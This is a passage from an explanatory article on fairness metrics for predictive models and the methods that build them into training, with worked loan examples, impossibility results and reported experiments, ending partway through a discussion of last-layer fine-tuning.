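# Fairness metrics as optimisation objectives, and the case against them

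## What does it mean to add a fairness metric to an optimisation problem?

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a predictive model treats two or more groups of people, such as men and women. Lenders, employers and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and they can use a fairness metric to check the results. Developers can compute the metric once a model is finished. They can also include it in the mathematical problem that the computer solves during training, so that the computer looks for a model that predicts well and keeps the gap between the groups small. Researchers in fair machine learning often do this, though some of them think it is a mistake.

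Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it ineffective to simply hide the sensitive trait from the model, because other features usually reveal it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), give the example of browsing history. When they wrote, visiting pinterest.com was only slightly correlated with being female, but a browsing history contains many such weak signals that together can predict a person's gender quite accurately.

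### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a function that takes the facts on file about a person and returns a guess about something unknown. For example, a bank may want to predict whether an applicant would repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and credit histories, and it knows which borrowers repaid. The training objective defines how well a classifier does on these records. It is a single number, and the training procedure searches for a classifier that makes it as small as possible. In the simplest case, this number is the error, the share of people for whom the classifier guesses wrong.

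Most classifiers make a yes-or-no decision in two steps. In lending, the model first produces a score, its estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay. The bank then picks a threshold and lends to everyone whose score is above it. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a bad loan costs the bank as much as turning away a good customer, the best threshold is 0.5. In a worked example on credit scoring, Barocas and colleagues assume that a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. That lender should approve only applicants whose probability of repaying is above six in seven, or about 86%.

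All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the people scored 0.7 should repay. Scores can be calibrated for the whole population and still be too high for one group and too low for another, so researchers usually check each group separately. Ordinary training for accuracy usually produces scores that are roughly calibrated for each group, as long as group membership can be inferred from the data.

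### Four fairness metrics

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would, so the groups' base rates (the shares who would repay) are 60% and 30%. Model 1 approves 60 applicants from A, of whom 50 repay, and 30 from B, of whom 21 repay. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group.

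**Demographic parity** asks for equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Model 1 approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The metric does not depend on who would repay, and Hardt and colleagues object to it partly for that reason. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve the 60 borrowers in A and the 30 in B who would repay, and it would score as badly on the metric as model 1.

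**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, looks only at the people who would repay and asks that they have the same chance of a loan in both groups. In technical terms, the true positive rates must match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here model 1 scores 50 out of 60 in group A, or 83%, and 21 out of 30 in group B, or 70%.

**Equalised odds** is stricter. It keeps that condition and adds a matching one for the people who would default, whose chance of getting a loan anyway (the false positive rate) must also be equal:

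P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Model 1 lends to 10 of the 40 defaulters in A (25%) and to 9 of the 70 in B (13%).

**Predictive parity** turns the question round. It starts from the people the model approved and asks what share of them repay, a figure known as precision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

For model 1 the figures are again 83% and 70%. They match the true positive rates only because the number of people this model approves in each group happens to equal the number who would repay.

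A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity, although the two sound similar. With an approval threshold of 0.5, most approved applicants in one group might have scores near 0.9, and most in the other near 0.6. Precision would then differ by about 30 percentage points, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

The bank then considers a second model, which approves 50 applicants from A (43 of whom repay) and 40 from B (24 of whom repay).

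| | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Gap (points) | Model 2: A | Model 2: B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% | 30 | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| True positive rate | 83% | 70% | 13 | 72% | 80% | 8 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 13% | 12 | 18% | 23% | 5 |
| Precision | 83% | 70% | 13 | 86% | 60% | 26 |

Model 1 makes 38 mistakes on the 200 applicants (19%), and model 2 makes 46 (23%). But model 2's selection gap is only a third of model 1's. Its gaps in true and false positive rates are also smaller, though they are reversed, so a good borrower now has a better chance of being selected in group B than in group A. The gap in precision doubles. Whether model 2 is fairer depends on which metric in the table one uses.

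### Penalty, constraint or several objectives

If the bank chooses demographic parity, it must still specify how the training procedure should trade off the selection gap against the error. There are three usual ways to do this.

With a penalty, the procedure minimises a sum:

error + λ × gap

The fairness weight λ sets how much the gap counts. Model 1 comes to 0.19 + 0.30λ and model 2 to 0.23 + 0.10λ. At λ = 0.2 both equal 0.25. Below that value model 1 has the lower total, and above it model 2 does. The weight works as an exchange rate: at 0.2, the bank will put up with one more point of error for every five points it takes off the gap. The data cannot tell the bank what λ should be. (Nor can most training procedures handle the gap itself, which jumps whenever one applicant crosses the threshold, so they use a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for it.)

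A constraint replaces the exchange rate with a ceiling on the gap. The procedure minimises the error subject to gap ≤ ε, where ε is the largest gap the bank will tolerate. A ceiling of 15 points rules out model 1, so the procedure selects model 2, and would do so even if model 2's error were 35%. With a ceiling of 30 points or more, it selects model 1. Some versions limit the ratio of the selection rates rather than the difference. A common choice requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher, which model 2 just meets (40 against 50) and model 1 falls far short of. Hardt and colleagues also state their problem as a constraint, minimising expected loss subject to equalised odds, but they apply it to the decisions of a model that has already been trained. Penalties and constraints are both well established. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341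 publications, counts 51 that use a penalty and 74 that use constraints.

The bank can also treat error and gap as separate objectives, without choosing a weight or a ceiling in advance. There is then usually no single best model, but a set of Pareto-optimal models called the Pareto front. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other available model does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. If the bank has only models 1 and 2 to choose from, both are Pareto-optimal, since the first has the smaller error and the second the smaller gap. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2020) propose training a series of neural networks along this front, from accurate but unequal to equal but inaccurate, and letting an interested party such as a regulator pick one.

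Running the penalty method repeatedly with different values of λ can miss points on the same front. Suppose a model 3 has an error of 22% and a gap of 20 points. It is Pareto-optimal, because each of the other models is better on one objective and worse on the other. But it has a lower total than model 1 only if λ is above 0.3, and a lower total than model 2 only if λ is below 0.1. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the penalty method will never return model 3, whereas a constraint with a ceiling of 20 points will. On a plot of error against gap, model 3 lies above the straight line between the other two, and minimising a weighted sum can find only points where a straight line touches the front from below.

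Wei and Niethammer argue that nearly all methods that add fairness during training have this limitation, because they minimise a weighted sum. Their remedy, Chebyshev scalarisation, measures how far each model falls short of the best attainable value on each objective, weights those shortfalls, and minimises the larger one. If error counts four times as much as the gap, and the three models are the only candidates, the larger weighted shortfall is 0.20 for model 1, 0.16 for model 2 and 0.12 for model 3, so the method selects model 3. In a three-policy example in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), all the policies are Pareto-optimal, but a weighted sum misses the one with the highest value.

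A bank willing to accept some randomness could toss a coin for each applicant to choose between model 1 and model 2. On average, this gives an error of 21% and a gap of 20 points, which is better than model 3. However, few applicants would like to hear that their loan had depended on a coin toss.

### Metrics that exclude one another

So far the bank has dealt with one metric. It might hope to satisfy all of them by adding more terms to the objective, and when base rates differ, arithmetic stands in the way. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the reason from a short identity. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then, within any group,

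FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the bank found a model with 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups, so that predictive parity and equal opportunity both held. Group A's base rate is 60%, so its false positive rate must be 30%, while group B's base rate is 30%, so its false positive rate must be just under 9%. Equalised odds therefore fails, and further training cannot help, because the identity determines each group's false positive rate from its base rate, precision and true positive rate. The conflict arises for every model that approves some good borrowers and some bad ones.

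Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Here a "positive" is the unfavourable result for the person, unlike in the loan example. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ that much, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

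*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. It considers three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, people whose true outcome is positive must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people whose true outcome is negative. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions of the conditions can hold together only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's.

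Demographic parity, too, conflicts with other fairness criteria. Barocas and colleagues show that when base rates differ, it is incompatible with calibration within groups and, for any score that carries information about the outcome, with equalised odds. Anyone who adds a fairness term to an objective has therefore chosen, before any optimisation begins, which kind of equality to pursue and which to give up. Barocas and colleagues warn against treating such criteria as "constraints that we can optimize for without further thought".

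### The charge of naivety

Favier and Calders (2024) write in *Cherry on the Cake* that using fairness metrics as additional objectives "has been criticized for its naivety". They add that nobody had yet given a general mathematical proof to support this scepticism, and they set out to supply one. They do not object to the metrics themselves. In *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, a short summary of the work, they call the metrics a necessary tool for evaluating a model, and argue that the trouble arises when a number that used to describe the model becomes its target. They invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

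Some objections are technical. A model may meet the metric on its training data but miss it on new applicants, or meet it by picking weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same group. Other objections concern the people affected, who may gain nothing if the gap closes only because the better-off group does worse. Legal and moral critics go further and doubt that equality between two rates was the right goal.

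## How is a fairness term built into training, and why is it so common?

The bank in the example chose between finished models. In practice, training starts with one rough model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that turn an applicant's file into a score. Each step makes the small adjustment that would lower the objective most. The selection gap can't guide these adjustments, because most of them move nobody across the threshold and so leave the gap unchanged.

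In-processing methods change the training procedure so that the model meets a fairness metric. Most replace the gap with a surrogate. The reductions method, described below, keeps the gap and changes how much each training example counts.

### Penalising what a decision reveals about the group

Under demographic parity, learning that an applicant got a loan gives no clue to the applicant's group. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, built an early fairness penalty on this idea. They measure the size of the clue with mutual information, a quantity from information theory:

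I(Ŷ; G) = Σ P(ŷ, g) × ln [ P(ŷ, g) / (P(ŷ) × P(g)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of decision and group. If decisions are independent of group, every fraction equals 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. The sum is 0.046 for the bank's model 1, which has a selection gap of 30 points, and 0.005 for model 2, which has a gap of 10. The second value is about a ninth of the first because mutual information grows roughly with the square of the gap. A penalty of this kind therefore discourages large gaps strongly but small ones only weakly.

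Computed from yes-or-no decisions, mutual information would jump in the same way as the gap. Kamishima and colleagues therefore use the model's probabilities. They average the predicted probabilities within each group, which gives a smooth estimate of the group's selection rate, P̂(y | g), and do the same for the whole population to get P̂(y). The objective is then

prediction loss + λ × Σᵢ Σ_y p(y | xᵢ, gᵢ) × ln [ P̂(y | gᵢ) / P̂(y) ]

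Here xᵢ is the file of person i, gᵢ is that person's group, and the inner sum covers the two possible outcomes. The prediction loss is a smooth stand-in for the error, which grows when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. (The full objective also has a standard term against overfitting. The paper writes the fairness weight as η.)

They tested the penalty on 16,281 records from Adult, a US census dataset widely used in this field. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive trait is gender. The shares of men and women whom an ordinary model predicted to be high earners differed by 18.9 percentage points. Removing gender from the model reduced that gap only to 18.4 points, while the penalty reduced it much more.

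| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, gender removed | 85.0% | 18.4 |
| λ = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 |
| λ = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 |
| λ = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 |

About 76% of the people in these records earn less than $50,000, so a program that predicted a low income for everybody would be right 76% of the time, with no gap. By that standard, the model in the last row, at λ = 30, has lost nearly everything it had learned. A method that Calders and Verwer had published two years earlier did better on the same data, with 81.3% accuracy and a gap of practically zero. Kamishima and colleagues also report that training sometimes gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small adjustment makes the objective worse although a better model exists further away. On artificial data, their results became unstable once the weight went above 200.

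### A constraint without local minima

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, avoid local minima by choosing a simpler surrogate. Their method works for classifiers that draw a boundary between the people to approve and the people to reject. Logistic regression is the best-known example. Each person lies at some distance d(x) from the boundary, positive on the approval side and negative on the other. The method minimises the prediction loss subject to

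| (1/N) × Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ) | ≤ c

where N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and z̄ is the average of the zᵢ. The expression between the bars is the covariance between group membership and distance. With two groups of equal size, it is a quarter of the difference between their average distances. In a linear model the distances change in proportion to the parameters, so the whole problem stays convex. A convex problem has a single valley, and training can find the bottom of it. Lowering c makes the groups more alike and usually costs some accuracy.

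Equal average distances do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose four applicants from group A are at distances 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four from group B are at −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the constraint holds, but the bank approves three applicants from A and only one from B. On real data, Zafar and colleagues found that lower covariance went with more equal selection rates, but they describe the relation as "only empirically observed".

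They also turn the problem round, and look for the smallest covariance among models that are nearly as good as the ordinary one:

minimise | covariance | subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ*)

L is the prediction loss, θ is the model's parameters, and θ* is the ordinary model's parameters. With γ = 0.05, for example, the loss may rise by 5%. This version follows the "business necessity" clause in US discrimination doctrine. As the paper describes it, an employer may justify some disparity on grounds of performance but must keep it as small as possible.

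A finer version limits the loss for each person separately, which can protect chosen individuals from losing a favourable decision. In one experiment, models predicted which of a bank's 41,188 clients would sign up for a deposit, with age as the sensitive trait. The basic constraint closed the gap between age groups only by removing clients of the favoured ages from the predicted subscribers. With individual limits, the model instead added clients of all ages, but it was less accurate for the same ratio of selection rates.

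### Letting the procedure find the weights

The covariance constraint suits a particular family of classifiers. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method designed to work with any classifier, including ones whose inner workings the user cannot change. The method reduces the hard problem of training an accurate model with a limited gap to a series of easy ones, each of which involves training an accurate model on weighted examples.

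Each fairness constraint gets a multiplier λₖ, which is a fairness weight that the procedure sets for itself. Together they form an expression called the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (violationₖ(Q) − εₖ)

For demographic parity, the violations are the differences between each group's selection rate and the overall rate, in both directions, and εₖ is the amount the user will tolerate. Q is the classifier, possibly a random mixture of several. Agarwal and colleagues treat the search as a game between two players. The learner chooses Q to make L small, and its opponent chooses the multipliers to make L large. The opponent gains by raising λₖ wherever the classifier breaks a constraint. The game proceeds in rounds:

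1. The multipliers start out equal. Those for "group A's rate is too high" and "group A's rate is too low" cancel out, so the first classifier is simply the most accurate one.
2. The procedure measures how far this classifier exceeds each tolerance and adds the excess, times a step size, to a running total θₖ for that constraint.
3. It sets each multiplier to λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)), so that the constraints with the largest totals get most of the weight. B caps the sum of the multipliers.
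4. The learner trains a new classifier against these multipliers, and the procedure returns to step 2. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by deviating from its average choice so far.

In step 4, the multipliers reach the learner only as changes in the cost of each decision. Suppose that group A's selection rate has been too high, and that the current multipliers add 0.2 to the cost of approving anyone from A and take 0.2 off the cost of approving anyone from B. An ordinary mistake costs 1. What matters for training is which decision is cheaper for each applicant, and by how much:

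| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.2 | 1 | approve, weight 0.8 |
| A, would default | 1.2 | 0 | reject, weight 1.2 |
| B, would repay | −0.2 | 1 | approve, weight 1.2 |
| B, would default | 0.8 | 0 | reject, weight 0.8 |

Training now gives more weight to defaulters in A and to good borrowers in B. If the model had perfect scores and access to each applicant's group, it would approve applicants from A whose probability of repaying was above 0.6 and those from B whose probability was above 0.4. Without access to the group, it has to approximate these thresholds using features correlated with group membership. If the adjustment exceeds 1, labels flip, so that good borrowers from A appear in the training data as people to reject.

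The procedure usually ends with a mixture of classifiers, like the coin toss between the bank's models 1 and 2. For simplicity, consider a single multiplier and a ceiling of 20 points on the gap. While the multiplier is below 0.2, the learner's best choice is model 1, which breaks the ceiling, so the multiplier rises. Once it is above 0.2, the best choice is model 2, which is well under the ceiling, so the multiplier falls. The learner keeps switching, but its average choice settles at half of each model, which meets the ceiling exactly, so the finished classifier tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which model to use.

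A bank that does not want to randomise its decisions can use a simpler variant, which tries a grid of penalty adjustments, trains one ordinary classifier for each, and lets the user choose among them. With two groups and demographic parity, only one adjustment varies. With four groups, three vary under demographic parity and six under equalised odds, and Agarwal and colleagues say the search then requires too much computation to be practical.

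The method handles any metric that compares averages over sets of people that don't depend on the model's output, such as everyone in group A, or everyone in group A who would repay. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all qualify. Predictive parity and calibration do not, because they concern the people the model approves or gives a certain score, and those sets change with the model. For qualifying metrics, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier has close to the lowest error possible under the constraints. They also bound how far it can violate the constraints on new people. For most kinds of classifier, this margin shrinks with the square root of a group's size in the training data, so halving it takes four times as many people.

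They tested the method on Adult, the COMPAS criminal records, law students' bar exam results, and a Dutch census. It generally matched or beat three older methods that alter either the training data or the finished model's decisions. Most methods cut the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census, where the error rose most in relative terms.

### A second network that guesses the group

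When the model is a neural network, developers can use a second network to measure unfairness. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models at once. The predictor estimates the outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay. The adversary predicts the applicant's group from the predictor's output. Training rewards the predictor for being accurate and for making the adversary fail.

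The adversary is trained to predict a person's group, and its inputs and training data determine the fairness metric. If it receives only the prediction, the predictor can defeat it by satisfying demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, the prediction must reveal nothing more about the group than the outcome already does, which is equalised odds. For equal opportunity, the adversary is trained only on people whose true outcome is positive.

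At each step, the predictor's parameters W move in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α × ∇L_A

L_P and L_A are the losses of the predictor and the adversary, and ∇ is the direction in W in which a loss rises fastest. The first term alone would be ordinary training. The second is the projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A, and subtracting it removes the part of the step that could incidentally help the adversary. The third, scaled by the fairness weight α, actively makes the adversary worse.

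This method is closer to the penalty of Kamishima and colleagues than it looks. The best possible adversary's average loss equals the uncertainty about a person's group that remains once the prediction is known. Subtracting that from the uncertainty before the prediction is known gives the mutual information between prediction and group. So if the best possible adversary does no better than guessing from the groups' sizes, the mutual information is zero. Zhang and colleagues also give conditions under which training that converges leaves the adversary with no advantage, but they note that neural networks mostly do not meet these conditions.

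On Adult, they aimed for equalised odds between men and women, with a prediction of high income as the positive decision.

| | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 63% | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 9% | 2% | 7% | 6% |

The new model nearly equalised the odds for men and women, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. It correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men and only two more high-earning women, and it wrongly labelled another 193 women as high earners.

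Early runs got stuck in local minima and often ended up nearer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, until Zhang and colleagues increased α and shrank the predictor's steps over the course of training. They call the method "hard to get right and often touchy". Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, report similar trouble in Google's product teams, where adversarial training too often caused models to degenerate, which made new teams wary of it.

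### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Google's replacement, MinDiff, went back to a plain penalty. Prost and Beutel explain it with a classifier that removes toxic comments. It should not remove harmless comments from one group of users more often than from another, so the penalty compares the scores that the two groups' harmless comments receive. The first version pushed the groups' scores towards the same average and the same variance. Two sets of scores can agree on both and still differ in shape, so that different shares lie above the threshold. The later version compares the whole distributions. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) gives its objective, for the case of equal opportunity, as

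prediction loss + λ × MMD(scores in A when Y = 1, scores in B when Y = 1)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. To compute it, one takes pairs of scores u and v and rates their similarity with a function called a kernel, for example exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Let S_AA be the average similarity of pairs within group A, S_BB the same for group B, and S_AB the average for pairs with one score from each. Then

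MMD² = S_AA + S_BB − 2 × S_AB

If the two groups' scores have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The original MinDiff paper, *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019), describes applications to two real-world systems. By late 2020, Google had applied MinDiff to several of its content-moderation classifiers.

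Researchers are still proposing new penalties. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, build theirs from the same three averages, with logarithms:

D_CS = ln S_AA + ln S_BB − 2 × ln S_AB

Because of the logarithms, only the ratio between the averages matters, and Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the penalty less sensitive to mere differences in scale between the groups' scores. They also prove that, for Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, D_CS is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and they present this as an advantage. This is weak support for the penalty, because half the Kullback-Leibler divergence is also never larger than the whole. Using half would not be expected to improve results, since doubling the fairness weight would cancel the change. Their experiments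 are better support, with smaller reported gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity than with earlier penalties on four tabular data sets and one set of images. They also report competitive accuracy and a trade-off that varies less with the training settings.

*MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, uses mutual information, as Kamishima and colleagues did earlier. Their version covers combinations of traits, such as race together with gender, and predictions with more than two possible outcomes.

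### What the toolkits offer

Developers rarely have to program these methods themselves. Fairlearn, an open-source Python package that began at Microsoft, and AIF360 (AI Fairness 360), which began at IBM, both include several of them, as does Google's Model Remediation library for its machine-learning software, TensorFlow. The table is based on Fairlearn's *Mitigations* and AIF360's *Algorithms* documentation, and on TensorFlow's guide to the Google library.

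| Method | Fairlearn | AIF360 | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information penalty | no | yes | no |
| Covariance constraint | no | no | no |
| Reductions, random mixture or grid | yes | yes | no |
| Adversarial training | yes | yes | no |
| MinDiff | no | no | yes |

The two larger toolkits also share code, as AIF360 calls Fairlearn's program for the random-mixture version of reductions. Zafar and colleagues released Python code for their covariance constraint, but neither toolkit lists the constraint.

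Fairlearn is under active development, and piwheels' *fairlearn* lists a new version in June 2026. But Google has archived the Model Remediation library, and its repository (TensorFlow, 2020) shows no code changes after March 2023.

### The case for the practice

The simplest reason for using a fairness term is that it fits the way developers already work. They train most models by minimising a loss, often with an extra term to reduce overfitting, and a fairness term is one more term to add. With MinDiff, the developer wraps an existing model in a few lines of code and trains it as before. Reductions require even less of the model. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, the underlying algorithm needs only a command to train and a command to predict, and no information about the fairness constraint or anyone's group. Prost and Beutel stress this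 kind of convenience because Google wanted to fix many models, and a method only specialists could use would not have spread.

Defenders also like being able to control fairness with a single setting. Zafar and colleagues say their method gives "fine-grained control" over the degree of fairness, and Google, in its TensorFlow guide to MinDiff, advises product owners to set the balance with performance deliberately. Some settings are easier to interpret than others. A ceiling of ten points on the selection gap means the same thing in any data set, but the effect of a weight of 5 is unknown until someone trains the model and measures it. In AIF360, the mutual-information penalty has a default weight of 1. In the experiment by Kamishima and colleagues, a weight of 5 took only four points off an 18-point gap, so a developer who keeps the default may well see little change.

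A third attraction is that the model often doesn't need to know a person's group when it makes a decision. Adjusting the threshold for each group after training requires that information, which companies frequently lack. Prost and Beutel explain that companies typically rely on users to volunteer demographic details, and that many users decline or later delete them. MinDiff needs the details only during training, and only for a small sample. Zafar and colleagues also give a legal reason for leaving group out of the decision, since using a person's race or sex can itself count as discrimination. Not every in-processing method has this advantage. The model of Kamishima and colleagues has separate parameters for each group, so it cannot score an applicant without knowing the applicant's group.

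With a constraint, the developer can also state the target in advance and let others check it. Zafar and colleagues chose theirs with a limit supported by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in mind, the 80% limit on the ratio of selection rates. Anyone who knows the decisions and which group each person belongs to can calculate this ratio without access to the model. Fairlearn provides tools for meeting such targets, but its developers warn that although their algorithms come with mathematical guarantees about how near a metric will get to zero, "this does not mean that the results are fair".

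Finally, the published losses in accuracy look small. Zafar and colleagues write that fairness often reduced accuracy only slightly, Agarwal and colleagues found the same on most of their data, and Zhang and colleagues' model lost only 1.5 percentage points. But all of them used the Adult dataset, where predicting a low income for everybody is already 76.4% accurate. Zhang and colleagues' model fell from 9.6 points above that baseline to 8.1, so it lost about a sixth of its advantage.

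## Does a model trained this way meet the metric on new data?

A bank that trains a model with a fairness term wants a small gap among future applicants. But training usually minimises a surrogate for the gap, computed on past borrowers. The surrogate can be small while the real gap is large, and a gap that is small among past borrowers can be wider among new applicants.

### When the surrogate is zero and the gap is not

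The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues compares the groups' average distances from the boundary between approval and rejection, so one applicant far below the boundary can offset three approved ones, as an earlier example showed. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that the constraint also does not depend on where the threshold lies. Suppose four applicants from each group have the distances in the first row below. If the bank lowers its threshold by 0.7, everyone's distance rises by 0.7, and the difference between the averages stays the same.

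| Threshold | Distances in A | Distances in B | Difference in averages | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower by 0.7 | 3.7, 1.7, −0.3, −2.3 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 50 |
| Higher by 0.7 | 2.3, 0.3, −1.7, −3.7 | −0.2, −0.2, −1.2, −1.2 | 0 | 50 |

The constraint holds in every row, however strict it is. Yet the bank approves half of group A at either threshold, while it approves all of group B at the lower threshold and nobody from group B at the higher one. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) had already noted that the constraint does not depend on the threshold.

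Zafar and colleagues later proposed a surrogate that sets the distance to zero for everyone except rejected applicants. Lohaus and colleagues find that this surrogate follows the real gap more closely, but still not well. In the table, it gives a difference of 0.75 in the first row, where the real gap is zero, and only 0.65 in the other two rows, where the real gap is 50 points.

Flexible models make the mismatch worse because they can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people far from the decision boundary, which changes hardly any decisions. Lohaus and colleagues trained a series of models on 1,000 records from the Adult census data. When the model was very flexible, tightening the constraint had no effect on the gap in test data. Tightening it reduced the gap only when a separate setting kept the model simple.

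Their own method, SearchFair, uses a surrogate as a penalty with weight λ, but checks the result against the real gap. It trains one model with λ = 0 and another with λ = 1, which usually favour opposite groups, then repeatedly halves the interval to find the weight at which the real gap is zero. The proof that such a weight exists assumes, among other things, that the objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards enough everywhere to have a single minimum. Under these assumptions, the real gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero somewhere between a weight that favours one group and a weight that favours the other. SearchFair produced gaps close to zero on test data from six datasets, and only one of the rival methods matched it. On the Adult dataset, however, every method that achieved demographic parity predicted nearly the same outcome for everyone.

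### Fair in training, unfair on the test

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not recur in new data. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) asked whether large networks also overfit to fairness penalties. They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using 80% of 223,413 images for training and the rest for validation. They then tested it on another 234 images labelled by radiologists. For each sex, they measured the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

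| Penalty | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss, on training images | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds, on training images | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Selection ratio, on training images | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss, on validation images | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalised odds, on validation images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
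| Selection ratio, on validation images | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

All the networks looked almost perfectly fair in training, including the one without a penalty. On the test images, the networks trained with two of the three penalties had larger gaps than the one trained without a penalty. The equal-loss penalty reduced the gap, but for the condition where it helped most, differences between age groups grew. To try to get around the network's near-perfect fit to its training data, Cherepanova and colleagues then computed the penalties on the validation images instead, but all three test gaps were larger than without a penalty.

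The test figures are weak evidence that fairness penalties do harm, although the result became a standard reference for the claim that they fail in deep learning. Only about 105 of the 234 test images show women, so the AUC gaps are noisy. On the roughly 45,000 validation images, the networks penalised on training data had gaps of 0.005 to 0.011, compared with 0.007 without a penalty, so the penalties made almost no difference. None of the penalties targeted the AUC gap itself, and Cherepanova and colleagues call them "bad proxies" for it.

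A penalty might also do nothing because the network has memorised its training data. Such a network makes no mistakes on that data, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups and an equal-opportunity penalty is zero. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* calls this an "illusion of fairness". A demographic-parity penalty would not be zero when base rates differ, because even perfect predictions would select the two groups at different rates.

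Later researchers found ways to reduce the problem. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the sensitive trait. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. When they applied an equalised-odds penalty to the whole network, the equalised-odds gap was zero on the training images and 50 percentage points on test images.

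They then trained a network for accuracy alone, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer in four ways. Some versions used a small set of images with equal numbers of blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women.

| What Mao and colleagues trained | Gap in training (points) | Gap on test (points) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0 | 50 | 91.4% |
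| Last layer only | 31 | 33 | 91.3% |
| Last layer, balanced images | 10 | 21 | 90.8% |
| Last layer, with penalty | 18 | 15 | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced images and penalty | 3 | 11 | 89.2% |

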